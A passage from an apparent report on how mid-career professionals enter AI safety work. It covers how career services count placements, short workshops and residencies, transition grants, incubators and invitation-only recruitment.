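The trials weren't about AI safety or experienced professionals, so they are weak evidence of whether Successif's clients find work, but they show that a small charity can run a controlled trial of career advice. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 290 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who change careers. High Impact Professionals would need more than a year to put that many people through its programme. 80,000 Hours turns away thousands of applicants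 a year, so it could choose 580 borderline cases, advise a random half and check everyone's job two years later.

### One job and several placements

Chapman credits at least four of these services with helping him. An adviser at Successif persuaded him to attend his first EA Global conference, where he met the founders of the programme that later supplied two of his references. High Impact Professionals gave him coaching and a place in its accelerator. Consultants for Impact invited him to a weekend retreat with about 25 other consultants when he had almost concluded that the move wouldn't work. He spoke to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and found most of his vacancies on its job board.

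If each of the four services counted Chapman, his one job as operations director would appear as four placements. High Impact Professionals names MATS among its participants' destinations, so he may well be in its total. The services don't publish lists of the people they count, so it is impossible to know how often someone is counted more than once.

Two organisations can count the same placement even if both reason carefully about what would have happened without them. Suppose that Chapman would have missed the MATS job without the conference, and would also have given up without the retreat. Successif and Consultants for Impact could then each truthfully claim a counterfactual placement, meaning a move that wouldn't have happened, or would have happened later, without their help. The claims would add up to two placements, although he took only one job.

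The opposite can happen too. If the accelerator and the retreat each gave Chapman enough encouragement, he would still have made the move without one of them. Neither would have caused the move by itself, even though he might have given up if he had done neither.

Services could at least ask everyone which other programmes they had used and divide the credit for each job among all the services involved. An equal split among four services would give each a quarter of a placement for Chapman. This wouldn't measure how much each service contributed, but their combined total would match the number of people who had changed jobs.

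### How many placements remain

Of the accelerator's 359 people, 79 moved, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have moved without the programme. The table shows how many moves the programme would have caused under different guesses about that number.

| Share who would have moved anyway | Moves without the programme | Moves it caused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 61 |
| 10% | 36 | 43 |
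| 15% | 54 | 25 |
| 20% | 72 | 7 |

Suppose the true share is 10%, which leaves 43 moves. If half of those people owed their move equally to the programme and one other service, and the two shared the credit, the programme's total would fall to about 32 (21.5 + 21.5 ÷ 2). If employers would also have found an equally good person for half of the jobs, the programme added something in about 16 cases, a fifth of the original count.

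Each of these steps is a guess, and moves that participants never reported would raise the total. But the programme costs so little that even the lowest estimates might justify it. High Impact Professionals valued its 2025 work at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its cost, which implies a cost of about $154,000. It reported more than 50 career moves that year. If only a fifth of 50 were real additions, each would have cost about $15,400, less than the $19,200 stipend that MATS pays one fellow for a summer. These costs exclude the time that volunteers and participants put in.

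Funders have started to judge programmes by such figures. In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, and was particularly interested in mid-career and senior professionals. It had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and received 474. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced $13.1 million for 28 organisations, more than twice the planned amount. They included Escape the City, a British career-change company for people leaving consulting, finance and technology. Many of the grants were for global health and development, so only part of the money will bring people into existential-risk work.

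Coefficient Giving judged the advising programmes linked to effective altruism by how many career moves they could produce for their budget. It found that applicants for funding tracked their results in widely different ways, and it was considering shared standards. Without them, a programme that counts everyone who changes career will look like better value than one that excludes people who would have moved anyway.

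### Whether advising adds to the queue

Advisers may be sending more people towards jobs that already have too many applicants. Successif tells clients that a single AI risk post can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes over a thousand. If an adviser helps one applicant get a job that would otherwise have gone to another, the field gains only to the extent that the first does the job better than the second would have. Clients who follow the advice and aren't hired have lost the evenings they spent on courses and applications.

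Successif answers that rejection is normal and that experienced people can do better by meeting people than by sending more applications. It suggests that clients set a monthly target for rejections or celebrate every tenth one. It also argues that someone with a rare specialism may search longer but will contribute more in the right post.

The advice about meeting people is good for an individual, but if every applicant followed it, employers would have more introductions to sort through and no more jobs to offer. Successif recognised that job-seekers compete when it published its research on the most valuable AI jobs in 2023, and it withheld part of the research to avoid helping people who weren't motivated by impact get the same posts.

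Its point about rare skills is stronger, because some senior posts attract no suitable applicants. Going by rough answers from the effective altruism leaders surveyed in 2024, filling a post that would otherwise stay empty is worth about three times as much as replacing a good runner-up with the ideal candidate. An adviser would therefore do the most good by focusing on the few jobs that employers can't fill, as headhunters do, instead of encouraging everyone interested.

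New organisations and volunteer projects can also create work, which is one argument for High Impact Professionals' track for founders. But a founder needs money as well as an idea, and a volunteer may never get a paid post.

For some clients, the best advice may be to keep a well-paid job and donate, as one reader suggested to Chapman. High Impact Professionals records donation pledges as well as job moves, so it can count helping these clients as a success, while a service that reports only career moves would count it as a failure. High Impact Professionals reported about 70 new pledges in 2025.

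## Workshops, grants and direct recruitment

In 2026, several organisations tried to bring experienced people into AI safety by methods quicker than months of advising. Some ran workshops of a few days. Others paid people to leave their jobs, or approached people who had never applied to work in the field. Most of these efforts are too new for anyone to know how many people found jobs through them.

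### The Lateral Workshop

Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley from 11 to 13 September 2026 for mid-career and senior professionals considering a move into AI safety. They offered to cover travel, meals and accommodation, and promised online sessions and check-ins afterwards.

The professionals they had spoken to rarely lacked useful skills. More often, these people couldn't work out the field's priorities or whom to talk to, and they had little free time to study. Some also struggled to judge a young field that lacks the usual marks of professional standing. Others misjudged which of their skills would transfer. Much of their specialised technical knowledge was less useful than what they had learned about dealing with people.

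Lifland and Brinton thought employers added to the problem. Being cautious about putting outsiders in senior posts may make sense for each organisation but still be bad for the field. Employers also rely on signs of belonging that tend to occur together and don't necessarily show whether someone will do good work.

This means rejections are correlated. Someone who sends ten applications, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 60% chance of getting no offer. But suppose half the applicants have a 10% chance with every employer, while the other half have no chance anywhere because every employer rejects them for the same reason. The average is still 5%, but the chance of getting no offer rises to 67% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10). Applicants with no chance could keep applying for years without learning why they are rejected.

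Lifland and Brinton wanted the workshop to give professionals a next step after an introductory course. Students can learn the field's ideas and customs from a university group, but professionals have nothing similar. The announcement described an operations specialist's route into the field as taking a BlueDot course and then getting "hired, somehow".

The organisers planned talks, small-group discussions, individual meetings and an evening with staff from Bay Area AI safety organisations. Speakers from groups such as Coefficient Giving, MATS and the UK's AI Security Institute would describe their daily work. Participants would also learn about typical salaries and transition grants, and work out where their experience might be useful.

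Applicants needed clear signs of competence in their current career and a wish to improve the world, including in ways that might seem unintuitive. They also had to know the basics of AI safety and be able to explain their concerns about serious risks from AI. A BlueDot course or regular listening to the 80,000 Hours podcast could be enough. The organisers wanted skills such as building teams, government work, cybersecurity, law and finance, but set no minimum years of work experience.

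More than 700 people applied to the workshop. The organisers expanded it but still rejected most applicants, including some top candidates they had no room for. Jacob Brinton wrote in an account of the applications that by far the most common failing was not having absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who explained those priorities clearly.

Some of the people who failed on this point had probably not read enough, while others may have known the field quite well and disagreed with it. Brinton advised applicants to look into neglected future risks, because companies and governments already put more effort into current ones. He thought many valid concerns belonged in neighbouring fields. A lawyer worried mainly about biased hiring software, for example, could be well informed but still a poor match.

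Applications written by AI consistently did worse. The organisers had discouraged but not banned them, and Brinton found that AI made applicants' reasoning, as well as their wording, more alike. This hurt good applicants most, because reviewers could miss what was distinctive about them. Other applicants repeated their CV when asked about their strengths. Reviewers gave credit for signs of commitment that required some sacrifice, such as running a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. Brinton acknowledged that reviewers must have misread a handful of applicants, even with help from subject experts.

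Brinton's account gives no counts, but it suggests a problem with the organisers' plan. They wanted to teach experienced people how the field works, but most applicants understood too little of it to get in. Brinton guessed that people learn the field's priorities by reading many different sources, and that this needn't take very long. If so, a cheap course on those priorities might help more of the 700 than a larger workshop would.

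Nobody appears to have published how many people attended Lateral or what they did afterwards. Similar workshops have about 30 participants, according to Kairos (2026). If Lateral admitted between 30 and 60 people, it accepted roughly 4–9% of applicants, making it about as selective as the research fellowships.

The organisers' evidence that workshops change careers comes from people who attended them early on. Brinton estimated that a retreat run by student groups had brought him into the field three months sooner. Ryan Kidd credited the Icecone workshop with bringing him from Australia and introducing him to the experts and funders who helped him expand MATS. People who favour workshops chose these success stories. A weekend workshop may also do less for a 50-year-old who is already convinced but can't afford to leave a job.

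Kairos claims more broadly that short workshops are the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to start working on it full time. It made this claim just after raising $50 million from Coefficient Giving, partly to run more workshops, and it hasn't published a comparison with other methods.

### Other short programmes

Kairos also runs the Global Challenges Project, a series of three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The spring event in Oxford, *2026 Global Challenges Project Workshop*, was for university students, but the project scheduled a November 2026 workshop in London for professionals. When Kairos took over the project, it said that a workshop cost about as much per participant as its remote research programme, SPAR, and had an effect on participants "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. By that estimate, a workshop could do as little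 as a tenth as much good for the same money.

Other organisers' programmes range from an evening of introductions to several months of work. BlueDot's *Context Week* (2026) describes a four-day experiment in Berkeley with 24 participants. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which hosts researchers and small organisations, advertised a series of working sessions in *Saturday AI Safety Studio*. *Bay Area Experienced Operators -> AI Safety Mixer*, from allai.events, listed 71 people for an evening in San Francisco on 3 September 2026 with employers such as MATS, RAND and FAR.AI.

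| Programme | Intended participants | Time | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' mixer | People with years of experience in finance, law, hiring or management | One evening | Contact with employers |
| Global Challenges Project, London | Professionals | Three days | Time to think through AI and biological risks |
| Lateral Workshop | Experienced people who know the basics | Three days | Contacts and a career plan |
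| Context Week | Newcomers and people already in the field | Four days | Deeper reading and debate |
| AI Safety Studio | People with three to eight years of experience | A few Saturdays | A finished project |
| Generator Residency | Mainly early-career generalists | About three months, full time | Practice, mentors and references |

The Studio comes closest to a work trial that someone can do without resigning. Participants work in small groups on real problems from AI safety organisations, such as how to recruit staff or design a programme, with guidance from mentors in LISA's network. They finish with work to show an employer and may know someone who can describe how they work. Emily Marais, the web designer who spent six months on unpaid projects, wrote in a reply to readers that she would love to see opportunities that didn't require moving away for months.

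LISA calls the Studio's participants mid-career, but most people with three to eight years of experience are earlier in their careers than that. The Studio can't help many people, because each group has 15 places and meets in central London. LISA also runs *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening of short talks and speed networking that gives priority to people outside the field.

Context Week focused more on understanding. Participants read primary sources, argued for assigned positions, and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. Each wrote a memo on their career options and next steps. BlueDot has ended the experiment. It plans to start the Deep Field Fellowship in February 2027, which BlueDot's *Programs* describes as "Years of AI safety context in eight weeks". The fellowship covers flights, housing and food in San Francisco, but an employed person would have to take two months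 off.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation ran the Generator Residency from 15 June to 28 August 2026 to address the shortage of non-research staff by training new ones. Residents received a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. They spent the first weeks meeting people in the field and refining a proposal, then carried it out with a budget and a mentor. Some could continue for another three months.

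*AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes the residency as a way to bring early-career generalists into the field. In the article announcing the residency, Topaz and colleagues hoped to place most of the job-seeking residents in full-time posts within 12 months of its end, so nobody can judge it by that standard until August 2027.

The residency may still help with the shortage of experienced staff, because several of its 27 residents worked on the problem. One of their projects was Lateral. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes another, in which Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers at AI safety organisations, found that new managers typically got no training, and then began piloting workshops on managing people. If researchers who have become managers can learn to manage this way, organisations will need fewer managers from outside.

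Kairos has also become more optimistic about young recruits. It used to think its most talented participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, but in 2026 it estimated five to nine months. This weakens one argument for preferring experienced people, that the field has no time to wait for juniors. But the estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth of those in SPAR, and Kairos says it is hard to be precise. Someone who becomes a useful researcher or organiser within nine months can still be years away from running an organisation of 80 people.

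### Grants that pay for the move

Workshops don't replace a salary, but two funders offer career transition grants. The table compares the terms in BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* and Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*.

| | BlueDot | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20,000 to $200,000 | No published range |
| Awarded so far | $5.3 million in 84 grants | No published total |
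| Usual time to a decision | About two weeks | Up to six weeks |
| Degrees | Rarely | Yes |
| Other paid work | Not allowed | Must report it |
| Applicants' location | Can't pay people in 23 countries, including India and China | Any country |

The average BlueDot grant is about $63,000, or five months' pay for someone on $150,000 a year. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 84 recipients had already had long careers. It doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it wants evidence that applicants are already moving towards the field, such as research, writing, organising or similarly strong work elsewhere. Recipients send brief weekly updates and have regular calls with BlueDot, and it may introduce them to useful contacts.

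BlueDot also requires grantees to work on the transition full time and doesn't allow even a part-time job. A finance director would therefore have to resign before knowing whether any AI safety organisation would hire them. The grant isn't a salary, so recipients have to handle their own taxes and, in the US, their own health insurance. People who only want to try something out can apply for a Rapid Grant of up to $20,000. BlueDot's *Grants* reports 1,359 of these, totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each.

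Coefficient Giving's programme was originally for people early in their careers but now accepts applicants at any stage. Its examples of applicants include a management consultant who wants three months to explore and apply for jobs, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each. For someone with a full-time job, this is much less work than many job applications in the field.

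The four past recipients it describes seem to have been fairly early in their careers. One had spent three years in a job he chose so that he could donate much of his pay, and another was a software engineer at Microsoft who used the grant for a master's degree. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company in 2021, received living expenses for a period of exploration that led to an internship and then a job at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. He estimated that the move would have taken several months longer without the money.

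It isn't always clear who qualifies for funding. Coefficient Giving may reject good applicants who could get similar support elsewhere, but it doesn't say whether that includes their own savings, which matters for former executives who could support themselves. BlueDot is less strict and only asks what the money would change. In May 2026, the two organisations also began reviewing Coefficient Giving's applications together for a few weeks, although Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. BlueDot's *The Bridge* describes another scheme, still in development, for people with strong records who are ready to leave their careers.

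Newcomers may also be advised to wait. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a field-builder telling one person in London to get coaching first and then ask about a transition grant, and warning that the coach might suggest waiting. Seeing a coach first could prevent a wasted application, but it adds another person to consult. Thirteen of the professionals whom Linnik and Ismaili interviewed called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They were describing the whole process, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from grants.

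### Starting an organisation

People who can't get hired in AI safety could start an organisation instead. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Halcyon Futures help them do this, usually with advice, contacts or early funding. This route seems suited to experienced managers, who may have hired staff, negotiated contracts and managed budgets many times. They also don't need to convince a hiring manager who wants five years of experience in AI safety.

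But founders have to decide what their organisation should do, which takes more knowledge of the field than most senior jobs do. Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027 because it thinks non-technical projects get too little support. It intends to back highly committed founders who already know the field well. A hospital operations director would probably lack that knowledge.

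BlueDot's five-day Incubator Week is similarly limited to people who work in or near AI safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity or another catastrophic-risk field, and who can bring a potential co-founder. BlueDot pays their expenses and offers up to $200,000 in funding. These requirements could exclude someone with 20 years in retail who might be very good at running a company but has no background in these fields and no co-founder.

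Early funding is also limited. BlueDot has awarded 19 Seed Grants for new projects and organisations, worth $1.5 million in total, or about $79,000 each on average. The grants cover the first six to 12 months. An average grant spread over nine months would pay for one salary of about $105,000 a year, with nothing left for other staff or an office.

A more realistic role for many experienced managers is co-founder or first head of operations, alongside someone who knows the field. Jim Chapman's unpaid post at Cadenza Labs, which came out of a founders' programme, was one such role. Some incubators look for founders outside the field. Sean Ahrens, a Generator resident who worked on the relaunch of Constellation's incubator, looked for them through his own start-up and nonprofit contacts and at events for people seeking co-founders.

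### Inviting people who haven't applied

Direct recruitment means inviting people because of their achievements, whether or not they have shown any interest in AI safety. The clearest example is Praxis, a weekend at the Lighthaven conference centre in Berkeley in August 2026. Chanden Climaco, another Generator resident, organised it with Saul Munn. They searched competition results for the best debaters of the past two decades and invited them, with no application process. The 40 expected guests included 20 national champions.

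The guests received reading beforehand, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They then attended two days of talks and discussions with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The organisers openly hoped to win the guests over, and afterwards helped those who were interested find openings and complete applications.

A proposal published later in August used Praxis as a model for recruiting mid-career professionals. Organisers would identify people by their track record and invite them to a short event. Those who wanted to change careers would get a grant to fund the transition and show them they were wanted in the field. The organisers would then match each person with a co-founder or advisers who knew the field, so the newcomer could concentrate on carrying out the plan.

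The proposer thought that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach a professional enough about AI safety to get started. The proposal was for the event to cover several kinds of risk, since someone unmoved by a talk on the technical side of AI might be alarmed by one on engineered pandemics. It would leave the field's internal disagreements for later. The proposer suggested mathematicians, physicists and communications specialists as possible groups to invite.

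This approach could reach people who would never look at an AI safety job board, such as successful executives with no reason to fill in application forms. For Lateral, Lifland and Brinton chose people who already understood the field's priorities, whereas Praxis chose people for their ability and then taught them about AI risk. Some of the skilled applicants Lateral rejected might have done well at an event like Praxis.

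Praxis doesn't yet show that the method works for people with long careers. The champions won their titles between 2009 and 2026, so someone who won at 22 in 2009 would now be about 39, and the latest winners might still be students. Nobody appears to have published how many guests changed careers. Debating also has public rankings, but there is no similar list of people who have doubled the size of a nonprofit without losing their best staff. To find them, organisers would have to rely on executive-search firms or personal recommendations, which could bring back the narrow networks they were trying to avoid.

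### Objections to removing the obstacles

One reader of the proposal thought a difficult route usefully selects for commitment, but accepted that family responsibilities can stop even very committed people. The reader also doubted that organisers could tell before an event who was committed. The proposer replied that changing careers is still a big decision, and that a respected professional would have no reason to do it without caring about the work.

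That reply is fair when the new job means a large pay cut, but weaker when a grant of up to $200,000 pays for the transition and somebody offers to find the newcomer a co-founder. Even so, inviting someone to a weekend event doesn't commit anyone to hiring them. An employer can still ask what the person has done since then, and use a paid trial for a job that requires a lot of trust.

The same reader doubted that people could learn enough in a week and a weekend, except perhaps for some operations jobs. They agreed that a short event should aim to awaken interest, because interested people will go on learning. But they didn't think people could study the field's disagreements by themselves later. They argued that most people can pick up a shallow version of another person's view but need help to see the world from it.

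Some interviewees in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a senior professional could learn enough context in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years or decades to develop. Their view supports recruiting experienced people and teaching them about AI, at least for posts where a mistake about strategy would be easy to correct. It gives less support to making someone a founder after one weekend, because a founder's early choices determine what everyone else works on.

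The reader also worried about removing obstacles before anyone understood their purpose. If a field recruits persuasive people quickly, they might persuade everyone to follow the wrong strategy. The reader was more interested in the ideas Praxis might spread among debaters than in the few debaters it might recruit. People who expect AI to start improving itself very soon might reasonably accept some long-term damage to the community in return for faster growth, but the reader wanted them to make that choice deliberately.

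Headhunting may also overlook people who are already trying to enter the field. The proposer suggested that recruiters keep track of professionals who had struggled to do so, and that invitation-only events run alongside open ones. But the proposer acknowledged that the plan included nothing for people who needed remote work or better pay.

Organisers could compare recruitment by invitation with recruitment by application. Kairos expected to run six workshops of about 30 people between June and November 2026. If it filled half the places on a similar series by each method, it would have about 90 people in each group. A year later, it could check how many from each group were working in the field and what their managers thought of them. Groups of that size would show only large differences, but even a rough result would be better evidence than the current hopes and testimonials.

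### Hiring experts for a single project

An organisation can sometimes use an experienced person's skills without asking them to change careers. LeahC, the commenter on gergo's post who introduces veteran lobbyists to policy organisations, says the lobbyists bring experience and contacts the organisations lack, and often feel they are doing something positive. She helps to organise the arrangement she praises, and she gives no results.

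She reasons that effective altruism's organisations can seem strange to people with established careers, who might be uncomfortable joining one permanently. A short contract avoids much of that discomfort. If the expert and the organisation get on, they can keep working together. Otherwise, the organisation has had expert help with a hard problem, and the expert can leave with a good story about an unusual client.

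A contractor also needs less context. A lobbyist hired to get an amendment in front of the right committee must understand the amendment and the politics around it, but doesn't need a view on when very powerful AI will arrive. The organisation still needs someone who can define the task and judge whether the lobbyist has done it well. It should also ask about the lobbyist's other clients, because representing a technology company may create a conflict of interest.

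If an experienced lobbyist charges $300 an hour, the $63,000 BlueDot spends on an average transition grant would buy 210 hours, or more than five full-time weeks, from someone who can start straight away. The grant could produce a far larger return if its recipient spent 15 years in the field, but it may not lead to a job. Contracts are therefore safer for well-defined needs, such as legal advice on a new grant programme or a plan for handling a hostile news story.

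Another proposal, from gergo, was to pair experienced professionals who are new to the field with younger people who know it but lack the track record to raise money for ambitious projects. The closest existing programme was Agile for Good, which connects younger people in effective altruism and AI safety with experienced consultants. A consultant could spend an hour or two a week helping a young founder draw up a budget or prepare for a difficult negotiation.

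Part-time help has limits. A consultant can design a pay system, but staff will bring their complaints about it to whoever runs the organisation. A chief operating officer has to know the staff and still be there six months later, when the organisation has doubled in size and the system needs changing.
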